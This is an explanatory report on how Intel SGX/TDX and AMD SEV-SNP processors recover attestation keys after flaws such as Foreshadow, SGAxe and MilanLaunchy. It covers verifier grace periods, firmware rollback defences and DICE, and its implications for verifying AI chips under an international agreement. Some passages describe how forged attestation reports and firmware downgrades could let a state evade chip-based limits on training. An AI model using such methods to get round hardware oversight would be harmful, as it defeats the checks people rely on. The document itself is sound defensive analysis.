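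Estonia also did not need to keep track of the almost 300,000 cards that nobody renewed, because they posed little danger once the Board had revoked their certificates. Most belonged to people who did not use them electronically. By contrast, an AI chip that stopped attesting could still train models, so an inspecting state would have to find out whether each chip that missed the deadline was broken, in storage or doing work that its owner did not want to report.

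## How does a patched processor obtain new attestation keys?

An Intel processor with SGX calculates its new keys from a root secret and its firmware's version number, whereas Estonia's cards generated their replacement keys at random. Intel can check the result because it kept a copy of the secret. *TEE*, an Intel workshop presentation (Anati, 2016), described this process, called TCB recovery, a little over a year before researchers told Intel about Foreshadow.

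### What Foreshadow read

Intel calls each program that SGX isolates an enclave. One of Intel's own enclaves, the quoting enclave, signs attestation reports for all the others on the machine. An enclave that needs a report first gets a statement of its fingerprint from the processor, and the quoting enclave checks that statement before signing. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain in *SGXPECTRE* that ordinary enclaves have no access to the attestation key because a malicious one could sign any report with it.

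Foreshadow let software read the memory of any enclave on the affected processors. To save time, a processor starts instructions before it finishes checking whether the program may run them, and it discards the results if the check fails. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work could still reveal data held in the processor's fastest cache. An ordinary user's program could carry out the basic attack. Someone who controlled the operating system could copy an enclave's entire memory, even if the enclave had no bugs and never ran during the attack.

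The quoting enclave kept the attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor derives again whenever the enclave needs to read its stored data. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) describe reading the sealing key from memory and using it to decrypt the attestation key. They then signed false reports, which Intel's verification service accepted.

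The researchers could make these reports describe any enclave, because only the quoting enclave checks that a fingerprint belongs to a running program, and they could now skip that check. The reports also did not identify the machine that had signed them. Under SGX's original scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel grouped processors of the same type and firmware version, and a signature showed only that some member of the group had made it. According to Chen and colleagues, who extracted an attestation key from a Lenovo laptop with a related attack, a group contained millions of machines.

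### From the patch to the new key

Intel repaired the processors by updating their microcode, the firmware that controls how they carry out instructions. The update clears the cache whenever an enclave stops running. *SoK*, a survey of SGX attacks by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, dates its release to the second quarter of 2018, before the paper on the attack was published that August. Operators also had to turn off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, because the second program could otherwise read the cache while the enclave was using it.

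A processor loses its microcode updates when it is switched off, so something has to reload them at every start. The operating system can do this, but SGX has to work even if the operating system is malicious, and these processors derived their keys before the operating system started. The update therefore had to come in the BIOS, the start-up firmware from the computer or motherboard maker. A machine that received the microcode only from its operating system might have been safe from Foreshadow, but it would still have attested under the old version.

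Intel (2021) later introduced a way to raise the version without restarting the machine. The operator has to shut down every enclave first, because an enclave that started under the old microcode may already have leaked its secrets. For the same reason, unless the operator has used this procedure, an SGX report gives the version of the oldest microcode under which any enclave has run since the machine started. Some updates still have to come through the BIOS.

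After its version increases, the processor derives a new provisioning key, which it uses to prove its identity to Intel. Chen and colleagues describe two root secrets in each chip. Intel generates the root provisioning key, burns it into the chip's fuses and stores a copy in a database. The chip generates the root seal key during manufacture, and Intel does not know it. Provisioning keys come from the root provisioning key, while sealing keys also depend on the root seal key, so Intel cannot decrypt what an enclave stores.

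The machine then sends Intel's server its identifier, its firmware version and proof that it has the matching provisioning key. The server can check the proof using its own copy of the root key. If the proof is valid, Intel knows that the chip is genuine and has the patch, because the old firmware could not have produced that key. Someone who had stolen the previous provisioning key could register only as an unpatched machine. In the original scheme, Intel then assigned the processor to a new group, and the machine obtained a new attestation key and encrypted it under a new sealing key. The machine had to do this once for each firmware version.

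Intel uses a similar procedure for its management engine, a separate security processor found in many computers. According to Intel, software on the machine renews the engine's keys automatically after an update that raises the version.

Verifiers must also learn that the old version is no longer safe. Under the original scheme, they sent each report to Intel, which replied that the signature was valid but the group was out of date. Intel let the customer decide whether to trust the enclave, although Chen and colleagues argue that an enclave with this status cannot be trusted at all. Today Intel publishes signed data that verifiers can check themselves. Fortanix, a company that sells software for TEEs, describes this data as a summary of which security updates exist and which versions are insecure.

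This data can contain mistakes. In May 2025, Intel's data for its nineteenth recovery wrongly required a BIOS update for some processors that needed only a runtime update. In the forum post *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel promised a correction for early August. The error made verifiers too strict, but only those that had requested the new data early. An error that made verifiers too lenient could last longer, because the operators of unpatched machines would have no reason to complain.

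### Why old firmware cannot calculate the new keys

Intel's key derivation is one-way, like AMD's. According to Anati, a newer version can obtain the sealing keys of older versions, but not the reverse.

A chain of hashes can implement such a rule. Suppose a designer allows for ten firmware versions. Hashing the root secret gives the key for version 10, hashing that key gives the key for version 9, and so on down to version 1. Firmware at version 5 receives the key for version 5 and can hash it to get the key for version 4. To get the key for version 6, it would have to reverse a hash, which is infeasible. The scheme is safe only if the hardware checks which version is running and withholds the root secret and the keys for all later versions from it.

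Newer firmware needs the old keys so that enclaves can still open files they saved before the update, but this means a flaw in version 6 can also expose data that enclaves stored under version 5.

### Data stored under the old version

Recovery cannot make leaked data secret again. An attacker who copied a sealing key before the patch can use it at any later time, on any computer, to decrypt files copied from the original machine. The patched enclave can re-encrypt its files under a new key, but this does not protect copies the attacker already has.

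The owner also cannot be sure that the old files are authentic, because anyone with the sealing key could have changed and resealed them. Chen and colleagues warn about both problems, and add that any secret a customer sent to an unpatched processor may have leaked as well. The safest course is to replace the secrets, for example by changing passwords and issuing new signing keys.

This is harder when many machines share a secret. The Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its transactions private, gave every participating machine the same 32-byte seed. Van Schaik and colleagues registered a server whose processor had publicly known flaws that Intel had not yet dealt with through TCB recovery. They extracted the seed, which could decrypt private data across the whole network, though they tested this only on their own transactions. Giving that server a new attestation key would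 not have changed the seed, so anyone who had already taken it could have kept decrypting.

### Certificates instead of groups

Intel has since moved from anonymous groups to certificates, and in June 2025 it removed references to the old verification service from its SGX guidance. The machine now generates its own attestation key and certifies it with a provisioning key, which still depends on a root secret and the firmware version. Intel calculates the public half of the provisioning key from its stored copy of the secret and issues a certificate for it. Servers with several processors register a shared set of root keys with Intel, which first checks that the keys come from a genuine machine it has not revoked.

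After an update, the operator fetches the certificate for the new version, and the processor no longer has to join a new group. According to Intel, anyone can check the certificate chain, so customers no longer have to send every report to the company.

Each certificate belongs to one machine, so a stolen key is easier to trace than under EPID, but the machine's owner has less privacy. The key is no harder to steal, because the quoting enclave still relies on the processor to keep its memory private.

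### SGAxe and the next flaw

As Chen and colleagues concluded, combining microcode updates with version checks was an effective defence against Foreshadow and their own attack. Intel also revoked the keys extracted with Foreshadow. But the patched processors had other flaws. In 2020 a team that included some of the Foreshadow researchers announced SGAxe, another software-only attack. Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) report in *CacheOut* that they extracted attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's service rated as trusted.

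Intel's earlier fixes had not solved the underlying problem. After Foreshadow, Intel cleared the cache, and when researchers found in 2019 that other small buffers leaked too, it cleared those. The SGAxe team found a way to move data from the cache into one of the buffers after the processor had cleared that buffer. In a later talk, *CacheOut and SGAxe*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues recalled that an earlier group had still measured a leak of a tenth of a byte per second after Intel's fix, which was a sign that the fix was incomplete. Their own method read nearly three kilobytes per second.

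To demonstrate the forgery, the team ran a Twitter bot that signed a report for anyone who sent it a message. The bot signed more than 100 reports in two hours. The team kept the field that identifies an enclave's developer constant so that nobody could use the reports to impersonate a real service. Verifiers continued to trust the stolen key for a month after the paper came out, which van Schaik and colleagues attribute to the time users needed to install BIOS updates.

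The talk also describes a possible attack on Signal, the messaging app. Signal stored users' contacts on its servers, encrypted with a key that depended on a PIN and a random value. The PIN was often only four digits, so an enclave limited the number of guesses. Signal kept copies of the random values on several servers, each of which had to attest before receiving them. An attacker inside Signal's network could have used an attestation key stolen from an unrelated machine to pass off an ordinary server as one of these servers, received the random values, and guessed PINs without limit.

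The Hacker News (2020) reported Intel's response that microcode had already mitigated the flaw behind SGAxe, and dated the fix to January 2020. The researchers' talk and the survey both date the dedicated update to June. January was probably when Intel announced the flaw. Besides updating the microcode, Intel had to carry out another TCB recovery to invalidate the old attestation keys.

Several more followed. The table shows the survey's record for desktop processors of the Skylake family, which Intel launched in 2015.

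| Attack | Published | What it could reveal | Microcode update for Skylake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Enclave memory and registers | Second quarter of 2018 |
| Microarchitectural Data Sampling | 2019 | Data moving through the processor | Third quarter of 2019 |
| INTEL-SA-00219 | 2019 | Eight bytes of every cache line | Fourth quarter of 2019 |
| Plundervolt and V0LTpwn | 2019 | Encryption keys | Fourth quarter of 2019 |
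| CacheOut, the basis of SGAxe | 2020 | Enclave memory and registers | Second quarter of 2020 |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | Derived keys and random numbers | Second quarter of 2020 |
| Platypus | 2020 | Encryption keys | Third quarter of 2020 |
| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | Derived keys and random numbers | Fourth quarter of 2022 |
| Downfall | 2023 | Data in some registers | None |

Intel did not update these processors for Downfall because it no longer supported them. A verifier that requires protection against Downfall must permanently reject them, even though their root secrets may be intact. Verifiers of an AI agreement would face the same problem if the agreement outlasted the manufacturer's support for the chips it covered.

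Newer processors have needed repairs too. Intel began five recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, the last of which was number 21 in its count. In a talk about their survey, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advised developers to plan for the next recovery and to assume that SGX would break again.

It is less clear whether this record counts against SGX's design or only against the processors that implement it. Anjuna, which sells software for SGX, quotes the original Foreshadow paper as saying that the attack exploited an implementation bug and did not undermine the architecture. In a 2019 article, Van Bulck and colleagues called the design brittle because a single leak of enclave memory also compromised stored data and attestation. Both can be true. Intel could repair each bug, but it relied on enclave isolation to protect the key used to attest to that isolation, so the next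 bug exposed the key again.

An up-to-date version number therefore shows only that a machine has fixes for the flaws Intel knows about. Skylake processors had been on sale for more than two years before researchers first reported Foreshadow to Intel, and the attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs. Recovery starts only after someone reports the flaw, and a state using it to forge attestation reports about its own chips would not disclose it.

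### If the root secret leaks

Processors could recover from Foreshadow and SGAxe because neither attack exposed the root secrets. Chen and colleagues explain that the processor uses these secrets internally to derive other keys and never places them in an enclave's memory, where such attacks could read them. If an attacker had the root provisioning key, Intel's server would accept a fake machine as a patched one and certify its new key.

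There has been one public report of such a leak from an Intel chip. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had read a processor's root provisioning key after several years of work. Lauverjat, writing for a company that builds on SGX, replied in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the processor was an older model and that the extracted keys were encrypted and unusable. If so, Ermolov obtained the key only in encrypted form, which would not defeat recovery.

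Root provisioning keys could also leak from Intel's database. A thief who copied it could impersonate every processor listed in it without touching any of them, and no microcode update would help. States that relied on this kind of recovery to check an AI agreement would have to trust Intel to protect the database. This is an inference from how the scheme works, since none of the sources on SGX discusses treaties.

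## How long do verifiers go on accepting unpatched machines?

A security update protects a verifier only once the verifier starts rejecting machines without the update. Intel can publish a flaw and its fix on the same day, but for many flaws the computer's maker has to build the fix into a new BIOS, and the operator has to install it and restart the machine. The verifier then needs data that lists the old version as out of date. Until it has that data, it gives a machine with a publicly known flaw the same result as a patched one.

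Computer makers are often slow to release BIOS updates. *SGX.Fail*, Genkin and Garman's talk on the survey of SGX attacks by van Schaik and colleagues, reports that updates appeared 37 to 329 days after major SGX flaws became public. Makers are cautious partly because a faulty BIOS update can leave a computer unable to start. A verifier that enforces a patch on the first day may therefore reject operators who cannot install it yet, while one that waits for the slowest maker accepts machines with a known flaw for most of a year.

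### Intel's early and standard data

Under the original SGX scheme, Intel checked every report itself, so it had to choose one grace period for everyone. Intel says some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one or none, and some a different one for each service they ran. It settled on a default that satisfied most of them. Each verifier can now decide when to move to a newer edition of Intel's signed data.

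A verifier that requests "early" data gets the new edition as soon as Intel discloses the flaws. One that requests "standard" data, or doesn't specify, gets the same edition twelve months later. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives these dates for the three recoveries that began in 2025 and early 2026:

| TCB recovery | Available as "early" data | Becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
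| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Intel tries to carry out two recoveries a year, so a verifier that keeps the default "standard" setting is usually about two behind. A verifier can also request an edition between "early" and "standard" by its number. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that this helps when a second recovery begins before the first has become the default. "Early" then returns the second recovery's edition and "standard" returns one older than both, so a verifier can get the first recovery's edition only by number.

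### One server, two results

Recovery 21 concerned only TDX. The flaws were in the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps virtual machines separate from the operator's software. Intel (2026) rated them high severity and warned that one of them could give the software managing the virtual machines more privileges than it should have.

Suppose that a server with a fifth-generation Xeon processor has every fix up to recovery 20, but its operator has not installed version 1.5.24 of the TDX module, which recovery 21 requires. Two customers check reports from this server. One requests "early" data and the other has kept the default. If nothing else about the server raises a warning, they get these results:

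| Date of the check | Customer using "early" data | Customer using the default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| 1 March 2026 | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| 1 December 2026 | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| 1 March 2027 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

Both customers' software is working correctly. The first customer learns that the server lacks a fix Intel has published, while the second learns only that the server has the fixes Intel published at least a year ago. Someone who reads "UpToDate" in its ordinary sense would wrongly conclude from the second result that the server has every published fix.

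This patch was also fairly easy to install. According to Intel, operators needed only the new module, and some could load it without restarting the server. Slow BIOS releases therefore don't justify a one-year default in this case, but Intel uses the same default for every recovery.

On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in versions of the TDX module up to 1.5.28 on the same processors, so a server with version 1.5.24 would have needed another update. Intel's published schedule still ended at recovery 21 in June, but Intel announced in an advisory for Xeon 6 processors that it planned another recovery. Even with "early" data, a verifier cannot detect that a machine lacks a fix until Intel begins the recovery that covers that fix.

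The two settings also matter when Intel stops supporting a processor. From that date, Intel no longer assesses the processor for flaws, and from the next recovery onwards Intel's data gives it no positive result. This change appears first in the "early" data, so a verifier using the default could go on accepting the processor for another year.

### Is twelve months too long?

Fortanix, which sells software for TEEs, has objected to the delay. In *Act now*, a post on the company's website, Beekman (2025) writes that different editions of Intel's data used to be at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months for the first recovery of 2024 and to twelve months for the one that November.

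Beekman's stronger objection was that verifiers could not tell the editions apart. Intel had signed all of them and all were valid at once, so a verifier that checked only Intel's signature might receive an old edition without knowing. A cloud company could then put off a security update for a year after the flaw became public without its customers being able to tell. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of recent edition numbers, which lets a verifier reject data that is too old.

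The post also advertises Fortanix's product, which already made the new check, so the company had a commercial reason to sound alarmed. But Intel's documents confirm both the twelve-month gap and the new list. The list helps only verifiers whose software consults it, and some software has had weak defaults. Phala, which runs a TEE-based cloud service, reports in its *dstack Security Update* that in early 2026 it tightened its default checks and removed a setting that let a client choose which server supplied the verification data.

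Intel argues that without a grace period, a change could cut off much of a service's user base before people could update. This was a serious problem when SGX ran mostly on personal computers. The owners were anonymous to Intel, and the service often had no control over their machines.

PowerDVD, which Genkin and Garman describe as the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on computers, relied on SGX to protect the keys that decrypt the discs. Many of its customers could not have managed a BIOS update, so it accepted machines that Intel's attestation service had marked as out of date. The researchers found that they could extract disc keys as a result. Enforcing the patch would have prevented some copying, but it would also have kept customers who could not update from watching films they owned.

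The argument is weaker for data centres, which have professional staff. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (Flashbots, 2026) reports that Flashbots had dealt with two newly announced flaws on all affected systems before Intel made them public, although it still had some other hosts to patch. But even a diligent operator sometimes has to wait for a BIOS update. The fastest release that Genkin and Garman found took 37 days, only slightly less than the old gap of six weeks, and the slowest took less than the new default of twelve months. The longer default therefore suits operators with slow suppliers, but customers of other operators will accept unpatched machines for longer than necessary unless they change the setting.

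A delay also limits the damage from Intel's mistakes. Its May 2025 data was too strict, and verifiers using that edition denied the best result to some Ice Lake and Coffee Lake machines whose operators had done everything necessary, until the correction that Scott_R_Intel scheduled for 8 August. Verifiers using the default edition avoided the error. After the correction, operators still had to fetch new certificates, and verifiers that stored Intel's data had to refresh their copies.

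### Choosing a different grace period

Verifiers do not have to follow either of Intel's dates. The simplest alternative is to keep using a stored copy of the old data, which usually expires after 30 days. According to Intel, a verifier can also tell Intel's checking library to ignore the expiry date, so a grace period has no technical upper limit. The library can apply a different grace period to each customer or enclave. A company could use this to send routine work to an unpatched server while withholding its signing keys from that server.

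Some verifiers may want to decide whether to accept a machine based on which flaws it still has. Intel's data lists the relevant security advisories, but the library sometimes left out those for the TDX module until Intel fixed it in late 2025. The error did not affect the overall status, so it mattered only to verifiers that checked the advisories.

### How the Secret Network stopped waiting for Intel

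A verifier can also enforce a patch before Intel does. The Secret Network, the blockchain whose shared seed van Schaik and colleagues extracted using ÆPIC Leak, had to do this in 2022. ÆPIC Leak became public that August, but Genkin and Garman recall that Intel did not plan to enforce the patch until March or April 2023. Without enforcement, an unpatched machine could join the network for less than one dollar and receive the seed. Many members believed the flaw did not affect them because the documentation required server hardware, but the network also admitted ordinary computers.

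Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* reported that the seed could also decrypt past transactions, back to the start of that version of the blockchain. The attack did not let anyone steal money. Guy Zyskind, chief executive of SCRT Labs, the developer of Secret Network, told The Block that the network relied on SGX only for privacy, not for the correctness of transactions (*Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022).

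The researchers notified SCRT Labs on 3 October 2022, and the company froze registration the next day. According to Genkin and Garman, it did so by revoking the key that gave the network access to Intel's verification service. This kept out every new machine, patched or not, but SCRT Labs could do it without waiting for a TCB recovery.

An upgrade on 2 November replaced the freeze with an allow-list of processor types that did not have the flaw. Secret Network (2022) adds that the upgrade ejected the vulnerable machines already in the network and deleted their secrets. Their owners could rejoin only after patching every known flaw. The network enforced the patch at least four months before Intel planned to, but it had turned away all newcomers for about four weeks. It also decided to admit only server-class machines in future.

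By the network's own count, the flaw affected fewer than 5% of the machines that had joined. About 20 of them had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and the company traced nearly all the others to known participants. It concluded that no data had leaked, but Blockworks reported the researchers' view that nobody could tell how many people had decrypted transactions. The count narrows the list of likely suspects, but we can't tell from it what each owner did with the seed.

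When Secret Network disclosed the incident, it had only begun work on a way to change its seed, and a new seed would protect future transactions but not past ones. It changed the seed after researchers later showed that they could forge attestation reports. At that point it also restricted membership to a list of known and trusted machines, so even a perfect forgery would not have been enough to join. This made the network safer, but newcomers could no longer join with a valid report alone.

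### Weighing false reports against true ones

PowerDVD and the Secret Network made opposite choices, and both are defensible. A verifier that accepts an unpatched machine may be trusting a false report, while a verifier that refuses it may be turning away an honest operator. Suppose p is the probability that the report is false, L the harm from accepting a false report and C the harm from refusing a true one. Refusing is the better choice when

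p × L > (1 − p) × C

If accepting a false report would do 99 times as much harm as refusing a true one, the verifier should refuse a report once the probability that it is false exceeds 1%. For PowerDVD, accepting false reports meant a few more copied discs, while refusing true ones meant a large number of angry customers, so it could tolerate a high probability. For the Secret Network, accepting one false report could permanently expose everyone's past transactions, while refusing a true one kept a single machine out until its owner patched it.

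The probability p also changes during a grace period. Attackers learn to exploit the flaw. Honest operators install the patch, so a growing share of the remaining unpatched machines belongs to people who are careless or have a reason not to update. A verifier can estimate when p will cross its threshold and end the grace period then, though it will rarely have good data for the estimate. Between rival states the estimate would be harder still, because the owner of an unpatched machine might be the one forging its reports.

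## What stops an operator from reloading old, vulnerable firmware?

An operator can install a security update, pass the verifier's check, and later reload the old firmware. The manufacturer's signature does not prevent this. A processor rejects firmware that the manufacturer never signed, but the signature on an old release stays valid after researchers find a flaw in that release.

An operator can easily roll back the firmware on a server. AMD's secure processor loads its firmware from a flash memory chip on the motherboard, and Shen and Qin note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an administrator can rewrite that chip through the server's remote-management controller. AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the operator might be hostile, although customers still rely on the operator to keep the machine running. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, says a cloud company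 might misconfigure the machine or alter a customer's program before launch.

Manufacturers have two main defences. One is a fuse counter, which stops old firmware from starting. The other is a version-bound key, so old firmware can still start but cannot obtain the key that newer firmware uses to sign attestation reports.

### The downgrade attack on AMD's first SEV processors

AMD's first server processors with memory encryption, the Naples series, had neither defence. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, exploited a flaw in how the secure processor's firmware checked signatures to run their own code there and extract the attestation keys of three processors. AMD had already fixed the flaw in newer firmware, but an attacker could reinstall an older release on a patched machine and exploit that.

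Those keys remained useful no matter what firmware the machines ran afterwards. Each chip derived its attestation key from its root secret alone, so every firmware version used the same key for the life of the processor. A customer could ask for a minimum version, but only the firmware enforced the minimum, and an attacker who controlled the firmware could report any version number.

A stolen key also endangered servers that nobody had downgraded. Cloud companies often move running virtual machines between servers. Before sending a machine's memory, the source server checks that the destination is a genuine AMD processor. Buhren and colleagues describe how an administrator with a key from any vulnerable chip could pose as the destination and decrypt the memory. The attack worked even if the source server was fully patched, as long as the customer had allowed migration.

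A cloud company could also use a stolen key to save money. Servers can fit more virtual machines by storing identical pages of memory only once, but encrypting the memory prevents this. A dishonest company could charge for encrypted machines, run unencrypted ones, and use the key to sign false reports that they were encrypted.

### Fuse counters

A processor can record the minimum firmware version in fuses, tiny elements that a high-voltage pulse changes permanently. The chip blows another fuse whenever the manufacturer raises the minimum version. When the machine starts, code in the chip's read-only memory counts the blown fuses and rejects any firmware with a version number lower than that count. The operator cannot restore a blown fuse by rewriting the flash chip.

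A chip has a limited number of fuses, so a counter built from them can only increase so many times. Binary counting would use few fuses, but going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means changing a digit back to zero, which a fuse cannot do. The simplest counter therefore uses one fuse for each increase. Designers may also want spares in case a fuse fails to blow properly, and Shen and Qin found that AMD stores important settings in three separate fuses. With that much redundancy, a counter that went up to 127, the highest value AMD allows for most of its firmware version numbers, would need 381 fuses. Once they had all blown, the manufacturer could still release fixes but could not use the counter to block the versions those fixes replaced.

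The counter also makes a bad update harder to undo. If the new firmware crashes under some workload, the operator can't return to the version that worked and has to wait for another release. If it doesn't start at all, the machine is unusable unless someone can install a newer version from outside. An intruder who could blow fuses might raise the minimum version above every existing release and ruin the processor.

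AMD's server processors have fuses for a cruder kind of rollback protection. Shen and Qin found fuses on the Milan series for revoking signing keys, with three numbered slots. Revoking a key blocks all firmware signed with it, so AMD would first have to re-sign the good releases with another key. AMD told Buhren and colleagues that Naples processors could switch signing keys in a similar way. Buhren's team checked ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had switched keys, although other researchers had reported flaws in that firmware in mid-2018.

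Computer makers seem reluctant to use permanent settings. AMD also offers fuses that restrict a processor to start-up firmware signed by one manufacturer, which prevents the owner from moving it to another maker's motherboard. Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers leave these fuses unset. They give no reason, but the loss of resale value and flexibility may be part of the explanation.

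Operators can avoid some of this risk by testing an update before they give up the old version. SEV-SNP distinguishes the running firmware version from the "committed" version, which Powell calls the anti-rollback limit. An operator can run version 3 while version 2 is still committed, and go back if something breaks. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the command that then commits version 3 and prevents a return to version 2. An attestation report contains both version numbers, and Powell advises customers to check the committed one. Until version 3 is committed, the operator could still reload version 2 and make the server vulnerable again.

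A fuse counter alone would not have repaired the Naples processors. It would have prevented further downgrades on machines that had installed the update and blown the fuse, but an operator could have declined to install it. Keys stolen earlier would also have kept working. Buhren and colleagues make the same objection to revoking AMD's signing key, and add that customers could not have verified which signing key a remote machine was using.

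### AMD's hash chain with five versions

Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the attestation key from both the root secret and the firmware's version number. AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP, introduced with the Milan series, and calls the resulting key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD's scheme uses a one-way chain of hashes, like the one described for Intel's processors.

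Suppose that the highest version a chip will ever support is 5. The factory gives the chip a random root secret, s5, and a hash function, H, produces the others:

s4 = H(s5), s3 = H(s4), s2 = H(s3), s1 = H(s2)

Each secret produces the attestation key for the version with the same number. When the machine starts with version 3, code in the chip's read-only memory checks the firmware's signature and reads its version number, which the signature also covers. The code then hashes s5 twice to get s3 and gives s3 to the firmware. On Milan, the same code then blocks reads of the root secret until the machine loses power.

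Firmware at version 3 can therefore calculate s2 and s1 but not s4.

Suppose version 2 has a flaw that version 3 fixes. A dishonest operator reinstalls version 2, exploits the flaw and copies s2. The operator can then sign a false report that gives the firmware version as either 2 or 3. If the report gives version 3, the signature check fails because the verifier uses the public key that AMD certified for version 3. If it gives version 2, the signature is valid, but a verifier that requires version 3 rejects the report.

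| What the attacker obtains | Versions the attacker can forge | Lowest version a verifier can still trust |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 2 |
| s2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| s3 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| s5, the root secret | 1 to 5 | None |

The last row describes what Shen and Qin achieved when they extracted the root secret from Milan chips.

The chain has to run downwards from the highest version. If the factory installed s1 and each update hashed the current secret to get the next one, the oldest firmware could calculate every future key. The designer therefore has to fix the highest version number before the chip is made, but raising the version later uses no fuses.

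### What the real scheme adds

The real chain has 256 steps, numbered 0 to 255. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), a later paper by a team that included Buhren and Seifert, reconstructed it from the firmware. For a component at version v, the chip applies the SHA-384 hash 255 − v times to the secret.

Milan keeps separate version numbers for four components: the bootloader that starts the secure processor, the processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode. When the first component's hash chain ends, the chip puts eight zero bytes in front of the resulting secret and hashes it once more to get the starting point for the next component's chain.

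The extra step prevents different combinations of versions from sharing a key. In the five-version example, a bootloader at version 3 takes two hashes and microcode at version 2 takes three, for a total of five. Swapping the two versions also gives five. Without the zero bytes, both combinations would produce the same secret, and a verifier could not tell which component was out of date.

Unlike in the example, a version 3 bootloader would get s2 and the result of the extra step on s3, but not s3 itself. It can still use s2 to produce keys for older versions. AMD allows this so that an operator who has updated a server can keep attesting under the old version while customers prepare for the new one.

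An attacker who obtains an old bootloader's secret can choose any version numbers for the components after it, and so could produce a valid key for a machine with a flawed bootloader and the newest possible microcode. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* does not treat this as a vulnerability, because the old bootloader's version number still appears. However, a verifier has to set a minimum version for every component, because one that checked only the microcode would accept the forgery.

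AMD creates each certificate on request, for a particular chip and set of firmware versions. AMD says customers can request certificates for versions it has not yet released, so that a server can attest as soon as it is updated. AMD can presumably do this only because it keeps a copy of each chip's root secret or something equivalent, as Intel does.

### A flaw in Milan's permanent code

In 2026 Shen and Qin showed how version-bound keys perform when a manufacturer cannot stop a downgrade. Their attack, MilanLaunchy, exploits the way Milan's read-only start-up code decrypts firmware. The attacker must control the server's software and be able to rewrite its flash chip, but does not need physical access. The attack takes a few minutes of computing on average to prepare and lets the attacker run any code on the secure processor.

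AMD cannot change the read-only code, and Milan has no rollback protection for its bootloader, so the attack will always work on these chips. AMD had known of the underlying flaw since 2021. In response, it stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's version number. Someone who uses MilanLaunchy today gets only the secret for the lowest version, which cannot be used to forge a report from patched firmware. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) therefore lists the attack as mitigated on Milan since that update.

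Some of AMD's Threadripper PRO workstation processors have the same flawed start-up code but no version-bound keys, so AMD could only recommend protecting their flash chips from unauthorised changes. Milan owners who do not use attestation are also exposed, because version-bound keys protect a verifier from false reports but do not stop malicious firmware from running on the machine. An attacker could install such firmware before delivery, and without attestation nothing would reveal it.

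Old firmware that can still run also gives an attacker a starting point. Shen and Qin used MilanLaunchy as the first step towards the root secret, and a fuse counter that covered the bootloader would probably have blocked that route on updated machines. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to use both defences if it can accept the cost of the fuses.

The choice between version-bound keys and a fuse counter would also matter under an AI agreement, although none of these sources discusses one. If the agreement required only evidence of what the chips were doing, version-bound keys might be enough, because a downgraded chip could not pass as a patched one. Some proposals go further and have the firmware refuse large training runs. With version-bound keys alone, a state could reinstall a release that predates the restriction and train models as before. Inspectors would see only that the chip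 had stopped attesting. A fuse counter would prevent the old release from starting, but only after the state had installed the new one.

### Measuring the firmware itself

AMD does not always change a firmware version number when it fixes a flaw. In December 2025 it released updates for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the update for Milan left the bootloader's version number unchanged. Verifiers can confirm that the fix is present by checking a bit in the attestation report. If none of the other version numbers rose either, the fixed and unfixed firmware have the same attestation key, and an attacker who stole it from the unfixed firmware could sign a report with that bit set.

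An attacker who gets past the signature check can also choose the firmware's version number. If they marked malicious firmware as "version 255", the start-up code would give it the secret at the top of the chain.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, avoids both problems by deriving the key from a hash of the firmware, so even a small change to the code produces an unrelated key. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* recommends this approach for AMD's processors. An attacker who started malicious firmware would get a secret derived from that firmware, and AMD would never have certified the matching key.

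DICE makes ordinary maintenance harder because even an update that only improves performance changes the key, so every machine that installs it needs a new certificate. The manufacturer can't issue that certificate until the firmware is finished, whereas AMD can certify version numbers in advance. Nor can several releases share one key, as they can in a scheme based on security version numbers if their number is the same.

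Under DICE, new firmware also cannot calculate the keys of older versions, so an updated server cannot keep attesting under its old version while customers catch up. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* still considers DICE the more secure design, but says its suitability for AMD cannot be judged without knowing what the company requires of its firmware.

Shen and Qin also suggest, as a compromise, mixing the public key that verifies the firmware into the root of AMD's chain. Firmware signed with an attacker's own key would then get useless secrets, while AMD could keep its version numbers and release several updates under the same one. This would not help if a fix left the version number unchanged, because AMD would have signed both the flawed and the corrected firmware.

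## What can be done when a chip's deepest secret is extracted?

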